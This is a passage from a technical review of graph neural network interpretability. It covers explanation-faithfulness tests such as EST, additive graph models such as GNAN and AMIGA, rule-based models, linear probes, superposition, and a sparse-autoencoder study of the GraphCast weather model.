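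In the graph with 3 red and 2 blue nodes, there are 64 ways to add back some, all or none of the other six nodes. Blue outnumbers red in 12 of them. Of these 12, the output flips in the six that include the violet node and becomes uncertain in the other six. Larger graphs have too many combinations to try them all, so the published program samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, does the same for the remaining edges and repeats this 50 times.

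To compare EST with older tests, Azzolin and colleagues deliberately built networks with irrelevant explanations. Someone could also plant misleading explanations to hide a network's use of a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity. The comparison used the coloured graphs and three other datasets. One contains handwritten digits, with patches of the image as nodes. Another is a version of MUTAG with 4,337 molecules. The last contains short texts labelled by sentiment, each with one comma and one full stop as unconnected nodes.

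The table gives the percentage of these explanations that each test rejected, so higher is better. The ranges cover GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. SMGNN penalises the size of the explanation, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes. Suf replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph that has the same label.

| Data | Irrelevant part selected | EST | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Suf |
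|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | Green or violet node | 48–49 | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 0–3 |
| Digits | Background patches | 100 | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 99 |
| MUTAG | Carbon or hydrogen atoms | 94–97 | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 99 |
| Sentiment | Comma or full stop | 49–62 | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 7–14 |

The older tests fail on the coloured graphs because of how they are designed. Robust Fid− deletes only edges, but the network counts nodes. Suf brings in nodes from a graph with the same label, which has the same majority colour, so the output rarely changes.

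Suf scored 99% on MUTAG and EST scored 94–97%, but a test that rejects everything would also do well on this benchmark. Azzolin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the coloured graphs and the digits, using explanations that contained all the relevant evidence. Suf wrongly rejected between 35% and 93% of these, and EST between 1% and 7%.

EST still missed about half of the green and violet explanations, probably mainly because it samples nodes at random. Suppose a graph has 60 red and 30 blue nodes, and the network selects the green one. If each sample keeps each node with a probability of one half, blue nodes will outnumber red ones in only about 1 in 2,000 samples, so 50 samples will expose the explanation only about 3% of the time. The explanation is much easier to expose when the red and blue counts are nearly equal. In an experiment with GSAT on the coloured graphs, taking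 more samples raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%, while the other tests stayed at about 17% or did not benefit. An auditor who already suspects that a network counts red nodes can do better by deleting those nodes directly.

### What happens under ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same three designs normally, without interfering with the explanations. The table leaves out DIR on digits and MUTAG, where its predictions were too poor to be worth explaining. The last column describes examples from individual training runs.

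| Data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Rejected by Fid− (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | One red or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | The violet node or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | The digit and some background |
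| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | Individual atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | Individual atoms |
| Sentiment | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole text |
| Sentiment | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentiment | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Emotional words |

Three of the ten combinations passed. GSAT found the digits, and SMGNN found words that a reader would also use to judge a text's sentiment. GSAT also got a perfect result on sentiment, but its explanation there is worthless because it is the whole input.

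The clearest failures are DIR and SMGNN on the coloured graphs, SMGNN on digits and DIR on sentiment. In these cases, the networks highlighted things that could not have decided the label. In one run of SMGNN on the coloured graphs, EST rejected 99% of the explanations it tested and Fid− rejected none. GSAT's explanations on the same data are a milder failure. A red node is relevant, but highlighting only one hides the network's need to count them all. The MUTAG results are harder to interpret because nobody knows exactly which rule the networks follow. The highlighted atoms alone are weak evidence about mutagenicity, but some of the rejections may be false alarms.

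These figures probably overstate how often the problem occurs in practice. Azzolin and colleagues chose settings that encourage short explanations, and they made DIR keep only 1% of the nodes in the coloured graphs and 10% in the texts, instead of 50% and 60%. The results still show that a self-explaining design does not guarantee faithful explanations. They also count against one proposed safeguard, making the extractor and the classifier share layers. GSAT does this, and EST still rejected most of its explanations on two of the four datasets.

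EST has two main limits as an audit:

- It may reject a faithful explanation. As with the older tests, the altered graphs may be unfamiliar to the network. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a deceived user.
- It does not detect redundancy, so a bank could pass the test by listing every payment the customer has ever made.

Passing EST is therefore informative only if the explanation is short. An auditor should treat a rejection as a reason to investigate further. The auditor doesn't need access to the weights to run the test, but does need permission to run the network many times on altered graphs.

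### Running the network on its own explanation

If an explanation contains all the evidence a network used, the network should select the same evidence when it receives only the explanation, but often it does not. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this self-inconsistency in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. They measure it by comparing the scores the extractor gives each edge when it runs on the full graph and then on the explanation alone.

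The immediate cause is message passing. The extractor scores an edge using the numbers at its two end nodes, and those numbers depend on the surrounding edges. On the second run, nearby low-scoring edges carry weaker messages, so the edge's score can change even though the network's weights have not. On artificial graphs with a known pattern, Tai and colleagues found that scores stayed stable for edges in the pattern but changed a lot for some irrelevant edges.

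To explain the difference, they propose that training gives some edges a fixed signal, high or low, while the scores of the others depend on their surroundings. In SMGNN on these artificial graphs, strengthening the penalty on long explanations made the scores of the important edges depend more on the edges around them. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. This trend fits the hypothesis, but it is a correlation in one type of network, and nobody has located the signals inside the network.

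Their remedy, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changes between runs:

$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

The two scores are $m_1$ and $m_2$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that scores 0.90 and then 0.40 is corrected to 0.45. An edge that scores 0.80 and then 0.78 is corrected to about 0.78, so it now ranks higher. The method doesn't require retraining the extractor and adds 4–6% to the computing time. To choose $\eta$, Tai and colleagues briefly retrain only the classifier on the corrected explanations and compare its accuracy at different values of $\eta$.

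They tested it on four types of network and four datasets. Agreement with the expected explanation improved in all 16 combinations, by up to 3.9 percentage points. But Fid− improved in some cases and worsened in others, so the gain in plausibility is better established than any gain in faithfulness. Tai and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs and redundant explanations may have caused the mixed results.

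They also describe two remedies from earlier work by Wenxin Tai and other co-authors, which are training the network to reproduce its own explanations and combining the explanations of several independently trained networks. With five networks, the second remedy requires about 400% more computation. In that work, explanations also included many irrelevant edges when the penalty on length was too weak, so a developer who relaxes the penalty to avoid degenerate explanations may get redundant ones.

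The green node would pass a self-consistency check even though it is an irrelevant explanation. If the coloured-graph network receives only that node, it counts zero red and zero blue nodes and selects green again. The violet node would fail the check, because without any blue nodes the extractor no longer selects violet.

Tai and colleagues' experiments show that self-explaining networks can do well when the label depends on a recognisable pattern. Before any correction, GSAT's edge scores matched the expected pattern with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on the four datasets. One of these is a collection of mutagenic molecules similar to the one on which EST rejected most of GSAT's explanations. The two results are compatible because the studies used different settings and the AUC measures only how the edges rank. An explanation can rank the right edges highest and still leave out some that the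 network's prediction depends on.

### When the smallest explanation is the wrong target

In an earlier paper, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) found a problem that does not depend on any hidden signal. They assume an ideal classifier that labels every graph correctly, including fragments, and prove that GSAT and similar designs then minimize their training objective exactly when every explanation is the smallest subgraph that keeps the label. They call such a subgraph a trivial explanation.

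Trivial explanations can fail to distinguish between rules. Suppose one network checks whether a map has at least one road, and another checks whether every town has a road. On any map that meets both conditions, the smallest fragment that keeps either label is a single road with a town at each end, so both networks give the same explanations. If a map has three towns and only two are connected, the second network's explanation should be the isolated town. But any town on its own has no road, so either of the connected towns is an equally valid trivial explanation.

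The 2025 paper also proves that trivial explanations can be completely unfaithful by a common measure, which combines sufficiency and necessity and is zero if either is zero. This happens when evidence is redundant. If a map has several roads and the network checks for at least one, any single road is sufficient but not necessary. This failure is much less serious than a degenerate explanation, because the road is still evidence for the label. An explanation that avoids the failure may be unusable, since it would have to include every road to have any necessity.

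The smallest explanation is a good target for one important family of tasks, those where the rule is that a graph contains a certain pattern. The smallest example of the pattern guarantees the label, because adding nodes and edges cannot remove the pattern. One such rule flags any customer who has paid a known fraudster. The guarantee covers customers who are flagged but not those who are cleared, since no single payment proves that the customer's other payments were innocent. It also doesn't cover rules that compare totals, such as whether there are more blue nodes than red.

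The 2025 paper's remedy is a dual-channel network, which combines a self-explaining network with a simple rule. The rule adds up each feature across all the nodes and gives each total a weight. A small third component combines the two outputs and learns how much to rely on each. In the colour task, the rule can compare the totals directly, so the self-explaining network does not have to represent a count as a subgraph.

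In tests, this combination used the channels that suited each task. On a version of the colour task without green and violet nodes, it used only the rule and was 100% accurate. On a task that required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, it used both channels and was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for GSAT and 95% for SMGNN. When the label depended only on a pattern of edges, it did not use the rule. On five real datasets, it was about as accurate as the ordinary self-explaining networks, with small gains on two. Performance on unfamiliar graphs was less consistent. On one altered version of the pattern task, SMGNN was 62% accurate and its dual-channel version was 43% accurate.

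The rule channel removes one reason for degenerate explanations, but the extractor in the other channel still receives the whole graph. In the task with cycles, the extractor could encode that a cycle exists by selecting an irrelevant node. The rule's weights show what it uses, because they are the whole calculation. Additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature, use readable components throughout instead of extracting a subgraph.

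## Can a graph model be simple enough to read as a whole?

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, proposed a graph model that a person can read from a set of plots. Their Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN) learns one curve for each feature and one for distance in the graph, and predicts by summing values taken from these curves, without message passing. The design extends generalized additive models, a statistical method from the 1980s, to graphs, and is one answer to Rudin's call for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

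### Curves and a sum

GNAN gives node $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell} \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\ell}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{|D_\ell|} \sum_{j \in D_\ell} \big(f_1(x_{j1}) + \dots + f_d(x_{jd})\big)$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is feature $k$ of node $j$, $f_k$ is the curve for that feature, and $d$ is the number of features. $D_\ell$ is the set of nodes whose shortest path to $i$ has $\ell$ edges, $|D_\ell|$ is the number of nodes in it, and $\rho$ is the distance curve. GNAN averages over all nodes at the same distance and weights that average using $\rho$. A sigmoid converts the score into a probability. To label a whole graph, GNAN adds up the scores of all its nodes before applying the sigmoid. A small neural network computes each curve, but it has only one input and one output, so a plot shows everything it does.

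Suppose a bank's graph has four accounts, each with two features: the share of its payments that are disputed and its age. All the numbers in this example are invented. The distance curve is 1 for the account itself, 0.6 for direct neighbours and 0.2 for accounts two steps away.

| Account | Steps from A | Disputes curve | Age curve | Weight | Contribution to A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
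| A | 0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| B | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.3, which corresponds to a fraud probability of 57%. If the total is split by feature instead, disputes add 1.5 and age subtracts 1.2. Anyone with the plots can repeat the calculation by hand.

A node's contribution can differ from the effect of deleting it. If B were deleted and D stayed two steps away, C would be the only direct neighbour and its weight would double. A's score would then fall by 1.5, although B contributed only 1.2.

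### Checking the plots

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a GNAN on Mutagenicity, the collection of 4,337 molecules. The features are 14 atom types, each present or absent, so every feature curve reduces to a single value. The complete model consists of these 14 values and the distance curve, which fit in one figure, plus a constant of −5.67. An atom's influence faded with distance. Calcium, sodium and lithium raised the predicted risk of mutations, while nitrogen and phosphorus slightly lowered it.

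A chemist can compare each value with what is already known and correct or reject the model. The value for nitrogen would be worth checking, because NO₂ groups contain nitrogen and are a known cause of mutations. GNAN gives every nitrogen atom the same value, whatever it is bonded to.

Other tasks need many more plots. For PubMed, a network of papers on diabetes, the model uses 500 words as features and distinguishes three classes, so it has 1,500 feature curves. Each curve is readable, but few people would read them all. The curves are also useful only if people can understand the features. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026), which applies GNAN to graphs of text, points out that a single number in a sentence's embedding has no readable meaning, so a curve for it would explain nothing.

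The height of a curve has no fixed meaning either, because multiplying every feature curve by some number and dividing the distance curve by the same number leaves all predictions unchanged (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026, *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*). Readers should therefore compare the products of the feature and distance curves, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also plotted.

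### Rules that GNAN cannot express

Because GNAN adds the features up, it cannot represent some interactions between them. Suppose a bank wants to flag a login when the customer's country and the country of the login differ. Each feature is 0 for home and 1 for abroad. The values of the first curve are $a$ and $b$, those of the second are $c$ and $d$, and the flag goes up when the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The rule requires

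$$a+c<\tau, \quad b+d<\tau, \quad a+d>\tau, \quad b+c>\tau$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $a+b+c+d<2\tau$, and adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d>2\tau$, so no curves can satisfy both. *SuperMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) uses this proof to show what its extension of GNAN adds.

GNAN also receives the links only as distances between nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of two six-node graphs in which every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two, but only one graph contains triangles. If all nodes have the same features, GNAN must give both graphs the same score, so it could miss a ring of three accounts that pass money around. Ordinary message passing cannot distinguish these two graphs either.

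### Accuracy against ordinary GNNs

The original study compared GNAN with six other GNNs on 13 tasks. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues retested it on ten tasks, seven of which were in the original study. The table gives the best competing GNN in each study. For the three QM9 tasks, which predict properties of small molecules, both studies give the average error, so lower is better. For the other tasks, the 2024 figures are percentages of correct labels, except for Tolokers, which is scored by AUC in per cent, and the 2026 figures are AUCs.

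| Dataset | GNAN, 2024 | Best other GNN, 2024 | GNAN, 2026 | Best ordinary GNN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell (web pages) | 85.7 | 86.0 | – | – |
| Tolokers (crowd workers) | 84.5 | 83.8 | – | – |
| Cora (papers) | 81.1 | 83.1 | – | – |
| Citeseer (papers) | 75.8 | 77.1 | – | – |
| PubMed (papers) | 86.9 | 88.4 | – | – |
| ogb-arxiv (papers) | 74.1 | 74.0 | – | – |
| PROTEINS | 73.2 | 73.9 | 82.1 | 81.1 |
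| Mutagenicity | 72.2 | 73.1 | 75.1 | 86.8 |
| PTC (molecules) | 64.9 | 67.1 | 50.1 | 59.3 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 76.9 | 80.5 | 65.1 | 86.8 |
| QM9, μ | 2.55 | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| QM9, α | 4.28 | 4.30 | 2.66 | 0.44 |
| QM9, HOMO | 1.40 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

In 2024, GNAN came first or second on nine tasks, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues concluded that a model can be readable without losing much accuracy. In the retest, GNAN did worse than all three ordinary GNNs on nine of the ten tasks and better than all three on the tenth, PROTEINS.

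The retesters were promoting a rival model, but they tried 30 settings each for GNAN and every ordinary network. GNAN probably looked better in 2024 because its competitors were weak. On Mutagenicity, the six other networks in that study classified 64–73% of the molecules correctly. Jeon and Park (2025), in *GDLNN*, trained three common GNNs on the same collection as competitors for a rule-based model, and those networks classified 76–81% correctly.

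### Extensions that regain some accuracy

The rival model, AMIGA, first searches the training graphs for motifs, patterns of three to five nodes that occur more often than in randomly rewired copies of the same graphs. It then gives each node $v$ the score

$$z_v = F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v)$$

where $x_v$ is the node's features and $c_v$ records how many examples of each motif it belongs to. $F$, $S$, $A$ and $B$ are sums of curves. The product allows a motif to have different effects on different atoms. For one molecule, atom types contributed −0.70, motifs 0.12, their interaction −2.25 and a constant 0.67. The total is −2.16, which gives the label "not mutagenic" a probability of about 10%.

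AMIGA did better than GNAN on eight of the ten tasks. On an artificial task where the target is the sum of the features inside a planted house-shaped subgraph, AMIGA's average error was 4.2, compared with 108.4 for the best ordinary GNN, but that target fits the form of the model unusually well. The best ordinary GNN did better than AMIGA on all eight real datasets. AMIGA also has no term for interactions between two features of the same node.

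SuperMAN handles interactions by letting the user group related features or measurements, which one neural network processes together. The network can represent any interaction within the group, but a reader learns only the group's total contribution. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and their co-authors applied this to patient records. They made a graph from each type of test, with the results as nodes and the time between them as distance.

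The first task was to predict which of 11,988 intensive-care patients would stay more than 72 hours. SuperMAN scored 97.4% on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and the best of eight other models scored 97.0%. About 93% of the patients stayed that long, so a random ranking would have scored about 93%. The second task was to predict Crohn's disease from Danish blood and stool tests, using 8,567 people who were later diagnosed and as many controls. SuperMAN scored 83.9% and the best competitor 83.4%. SuperMAN performed about as well as the best competitor on both tasks, and with three runs per model, its leads could be due to chance.

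Grouping features made the model somewhat harder to read. The best grouping for Crohn's disease sorted 17 tests into seven groups, one of which combined six white blood cell counts. A doctor could see that the white cells raised a patient's risk, but not which type was responsible. Replacing the grouped features with an ordinary GNAN lowered the score by about 4.4%.

*Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (2025) reports similar success in predicting deaths from blood tests. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) extends the approach to hypergraphs, where one link can join many nodes, such as all the patients on a ward. The extended model keeps the feature curves, but a small neural network sets each neighbour's weight, so there is no single distance curve to plot.

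### Filters and prototypes

Graph kernel networks and prototype networks compare the input with learned examples. A graph kernel network learns a set of small graphs, called filters. It compares each node's neighbourhood with every filter, often by counting the walks they share, and a standard neural network turns the totals into a label. A prototype network runs ordinary message passing and compares the resulting embeddings with those of learned prototypes, which developers can match to pieces of real graphs. Users can look at the filters and prototypes, but they cannot read the final neural network of the first type or the message passing of the second.

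Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tested how well these examples explain the decisions. Their evaluation, AIM, uses ten measures covering explanations of single cases, the learned examples themselves and the agreement between the two. They applied it to two graph kernel networks (KerGNN and GKNN), a prototype network (ProtGNN) and two ordinary GNNs on six datasets. The models' accuracy was broadly similar, though it varied by task. ProtGNN classified 89% of the MUTAG molecules correctly, compared with 82% for GIN, one of the ordinary GNNs, but on PROTEINS ProtGNN reached 66% and GIN 75%.

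On artificial graphs with known patterns, a post-hoc explanation of GIN had an overlap of 0.51 with the expected nodes, where 1 is a perfect match. GKNN reached 0.49, and the other two only 0.33. Repeated explanations of the same case often differed, especially on real data. Many of the filters and prototypes were also redundant, because their similarity scores rose and fell together.

Another result casts doubt on whether reading the examples is useful. When Proszewska and Siddharth randomly altered the filters and prototypes, the explanations of single cases hardly changed, so someone who studies the filters may learn little about why the network labelled a particular molecule as it did. However, the test compares only which nodes the explanations highlight, so altering the filters could have changed the predictions without changing the highlights. The explanations also came from separate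 methods based on Shapley values or gradients, and any errors in these methods would look like faults in the networks.

Proszewska and Siddharth used the results to design a new graph kernel network, xGKN. It counts only walks that start at the node under examination, which ties each similarity score more closely to one node, and it can replace the final neural network with a single layer of weights. Its overlap with the expected nodes was 0.50 on the artificial graphs, compared with 0.33 for KerGNN, and 0.80 on MUTAG, compared with 0.76. It was also slightly more accurate than KerGNN on both MUTAG and PROTEINS. Other researchers need to confirm these gains, because the same team designed the test and then designed the model to do well on it.

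### Rules and proofs

GDLNN, Jeon and Park's model, describes graphs by written patterns. In a graph of payments, a pattern might be "an account less than a year old pays an account with more than 30% disputed payments". The program searches for one pattern per training graph and scores each by

$$\frac{\text{matching graphs with the right label}}{\text{all matching graphs} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ penalizes rare patterns. With $\epsilon = 1$, a pattern that matches 50 fraud cases and 5 honest ones scores 0.89, and a pattern that matches a single fraud case scores 0.50. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, both score about 0.91.

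GDLNN feeds the best patterns into a standard neural network as yes-or-no inputs. On the Mutagenicity dataset, it keeps between about 35 and 3,470 patterns, depending on the settings. A person can read each pattern but not the network that combines them, so Jeon and Park explain the network's predictions with LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around a single case. The resulting explanations use readable patterns, but the doubts about post-hoc explanation still apply.

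It was the most accurate model on eight of nine datasets. An older model, PL4XGL, is a better test of what readability costs, because it labels each graph using only the highest-weighted pattern that fits. It did better than the best of the three GNNs on five datasets and worse on four:

| Dataset | PL4XGL (%) | Best GNN (%) | GDLNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 86.3 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| BACE | 82.8 | 81.1 | 84.4 |
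| PTC | 67.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| MUTAG | 100 | 94.0 | 100 |
| BA-2Motifs | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Mutagenicity | 76.9 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| NCI1 | 72.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| PROTEINS | 62.1 | 72.8 | 68.1 |
| ENZYMES | 50.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |

Some of the wins rest on very few test cases. PTC has 344 molecules, so a test set made of a tenth of them has about 34, and a lead of 5.3 percentage points amounts to less than two molecules.

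Another approach is to restrict a GNN enough that someone can prove a set of rules matches it. Suppose a network gives an account 1 point if it is new and 2 points if any neighbour is a known fraudster, and flags it at 2 points or more. The network takes the maximum over the neighbours, so the number of fraudulent neighbours makes no difference. The four possible cases score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and checking them proves that the network flags an account exactly when it has a fraudulent neighbour. This rule holds for every graph, unlike rules fitted to a sample of predictions. With 20 yes-or-no features per account and 20 maxima over the neighbours, there would be $2^{40}$ cases, about a trillion, so a proof would need a cleverer method than checking each case, and the rules might be very long.

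Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Alessio Ragno, Marc Plantevit and Céline Robardet whose layers express decisions as logical rules. They note that it works only for classification and that complex tasks may produce long, deeply nested formulas.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

On molecules, graph models simple enough to read as a whole are often less accurate than ordinary GNNs. In the 2026 retest, the best ordinary GNN was more accurate than GNAN, AMIGA and a third additive model on seven of the eight real datasets. Its lead over the best readable model ranged from about 2 points of AUC on PTC to 10 on NCI1. On citation networks, GNAN lost at most 2 points, but only its own designers measured this.

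Tolokers is the closest of these datasets to a social decision. Its nodes are people who do small paid jobs online, its edges join people who worked on the same task, and the model predicts who has been banned from a project. GNAN's lead of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs. The labels are past bans, so a model that scores well reproduces those bans whether or not they were fair.

The intensive-care and Crohn's tests used real patient records, but no doctor acted on the predictions. Each graph also links one patient's test results over time, with no links between patients, so a hospital that wants to predict infections from contacts between patients can learn little from the findings.

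## What has been learned by inspecting the inside of trained graph networks?

A developer who wants the accuracy of an ordinary GNN has to accept a network that nobody can understand as a whole. Inspecting its internals is one way to find out how it works. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the questions of whether a network encodes some property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm leads from the input to the output. A correlation can answer only the first question. Most studies of GNNs have found correlations, a few have changed something inside the network, and the best evidence about a whole algorithm comes from small networks that compute shortest paths.

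### Neurons that match a description

The earliest of these studies, *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023), looked for single neurons that respond to something a person can name. A neuron in a GNN is one position in the list of numbers that every node holds after a given layer, so it has a separate value at every node. A concept is a yes-or-no description of a node, such as "is a nitrogen atom" or "is next to an oxygen atom". The program searched for the combination of such descriptions, joined with "and", "or" and "not", that best matched the nodes where a neuron was active.

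The matching score is the product of two fractions. The first is the overlap, which is the number of nodes that fit the concept and on which the neuron is active, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on nodes fitting the concept. Suppose a neuron is active on ten atoms, eight of which fit the concept, and two other atoms also fit. The overlap is 8/12. If the eight atoms carry 90% of the activation, the score is 8/12 × 0.9, or 0.6.

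In a network trained on the MUTAG molecules, one neuron matched the NO₂ group with a score of 0.93. In a network that sorts Reddit threads into discussions and question-and-answer sessions, some neurons responded to a few users connected to many others. A third network classified films as action or romance. One neuron, active on nodes with at most seven links, counted strongly towards action, and another, active on nodes with at most five, counted strongly towards romance. Both neurons had simple descriptions, but knowing only that the network "detects nodes with few links" would not be enough to tell which genre it would predict.

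The match between a neuron and a concept is a correlation. A neuron's effect on the final score is easier to establish if the network ends in a single layer of weights, because the neuron then contributes its pooled value times its weight. Xuanyuan and colleagues also considered measuring neurons' importance by erasing them, but found this a poor test because many neurons were redundant. At least three neurons in the MUTAG network detected roughly the same NO₂ groups. Erasing one may change very little, just as deleting one of two payments to fraudsters may leave a customer flagged.

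The neurons that mattered most for the predictions on MUTAG and Reddit typically scored only about 0.5, so the descriptions fit them loosely. Training on MUTAG for 400 passes through the data instead of 100 left test accuracy unchanged but made the neurons much harder to describe.

### Linear probes

A network may spread a concept over many neurons, none of which matches it well alone. A linear probe is a simple model that looks for the concept in a weighted sum of all the neurons:

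$$s = w \cdot z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers inside the network, and the researcher fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on examples where the property is known. If $s$ predicts the property on new examples, $z$ contains information about the property. The weights $w$ also give the direction in which the network represents the property. But the rest of the network may not use that direction, and Barez and colleagues caution researchers about what they conclude from the presence of information.

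A S, Ranasinghe and Tam found in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2026) that a successful probe may not show that the network learned anything. They studied SynFlowNet, which designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and documented reactions. It processes each molecule with a graph transformer, a relative of the GNN that relies on attention, and condenses it into 256 numbers. They fitted probes for eleven properties of 32,054 molecules. The probes accounted for 99.6% of the variation in molecular size and 59% in a standard score of drug-likeness, and detected halogens, such as chlorine, almost perfectly.

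The researchers then repeated the test on an untrained version of the network with random weights. The probe explained 58.1% of the variation in drug-likeness using the untrained network and 58.6% using the trained one. It predicted size slightly better from the untrained network. Training improved none of the eleven scores by more than 0.036 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A likely reason is that random weights scramble the information about a molecule's atoms without destroying it, so a probe can still recover it.

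Training changed SynFlowNet, since only the trained version produces high-scoring molecules that chemists could make, but the probes did not detect what had changed. A S and colleagues used only one set of random weights, though such small differences are unlikely to become important with another. They could not test whether SynFlowNet uses the properties when it designs a molecule, because the trained weights no longer exist and only the saved lists of numbers remain. If a company claims that its fraud detector "understands" money laundering because a probe can read it from the network, it is sensible to ask how well the probe does on an untrained copy.

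### Several features in one direction

Naming neurons or directions is most useful if each feature has its own. In superposition, several features share the same internal directions. In *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) studied when this occurs in GNNs. They created graphs containing triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. One label required both a triangle and a hexagon, and the other both a square and a pentagon. The only input for each node was its number of links, so the network had to detect the shapes through message passing.

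Each node held 16 numbers, more than enough for four separate directions. The researchers trained 250 copies of each kind of network and used probes to find the direction for each shape. They then counted the copies in which at least one pair of shapes had nearly the same direction, meaning an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 (an angle of less than about 26 degrees). The table gives the percentages for the nodes' numbers and for the whole graph's numbers after pooling. The GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

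| Network | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, max pooling | Graph, mean pooling | Graph, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 78.8 | 44.9 | 20.2 |
| GIN | 44.4 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| GAT | 64.1 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 |

Shapes of similar size, such as triangles and squares, most often shared a direction. Pertl and colleagues attribute this to message passing. A GNN can detect a cycle only through walks that leave a node and return to it, and the detectors for different cycles reuse many of the same short walks. In a payments graph, an inspector who suppressed the direction for "ring of three accounts" might therefore also suppress "ring of four".

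Pooling is a readout that takes the mean or the maximum of the nodes' numbers. A maximum makes it harder to keep two shapes in the same neuron, because a strong response to one hides the response to the other. The researchers recommend sharper pooling for this reason. In the table, though, the benefit is large only for the GCN. For the other two networks, the benefit is small at the node level, and sharing increases at the graph level.

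Making the network wider did not reliably separate the features either. In another experiment, each node had one of 16 types or none, and the network had to report which types occurred on two adjacent nodes. The researchers divided the number of features by the effective number of directions they occupied, so four features in two directions would score 2. As the last layer grew wider, this score fell, rose at around 16 neurons, then fell again. In the widest networks, the graph-level features were almost fully separate, but the node-level features often overlapped about as much as random directions, or more.

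These experiments change a network's design before training and measure the result. They are good evidence that design choices affect superposition, but they do not involve editing a trained network to see how it uses a shared direction.

### Sparse autoencoders and a hurricane feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that tries to separate features that share neurons. It rewrites each node's list of numbers $v$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

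$$v \approx W\alpha + b$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly each one is active. Training adjusts the dictionary to reconstruct $v$ as closely as possible while keeping most entries of $\alpha$ at zero. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each direction means.

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this method to GraphCast, a GNN weather model from Google DeepMind with 36.7 million weights. Its nodes are 40,962 points on a mesh covering the Earth, and each holds 512 numbers that are updated in 16 rounds of message passing. They recorded these numbers after the eighth round for 40 years of weather. For the hurricane results, they used a dictionary of 4,096 directions, at most 32 of which could be active at a node.

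One direction was active mainly where there was a tropical cyclone, such as a hurricane or typhoon. Used as a detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. F1 combines the share of cyclone nodes that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the direction would find about half of the cyclone nodes, and about half of its detections would be false. Cyclones were hard to detect because only about one node in 10,000 contained one.

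The researchers then ran a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida and multiplied the activity of this direction at every step by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. A larger factor produced stronger winds and lower pressure, and a smaller one produced a weaker storm. With all but the largest factor, the storm kept roughly to its path and faded over land. At 1.5, it grew out of control in a physically impossible way.

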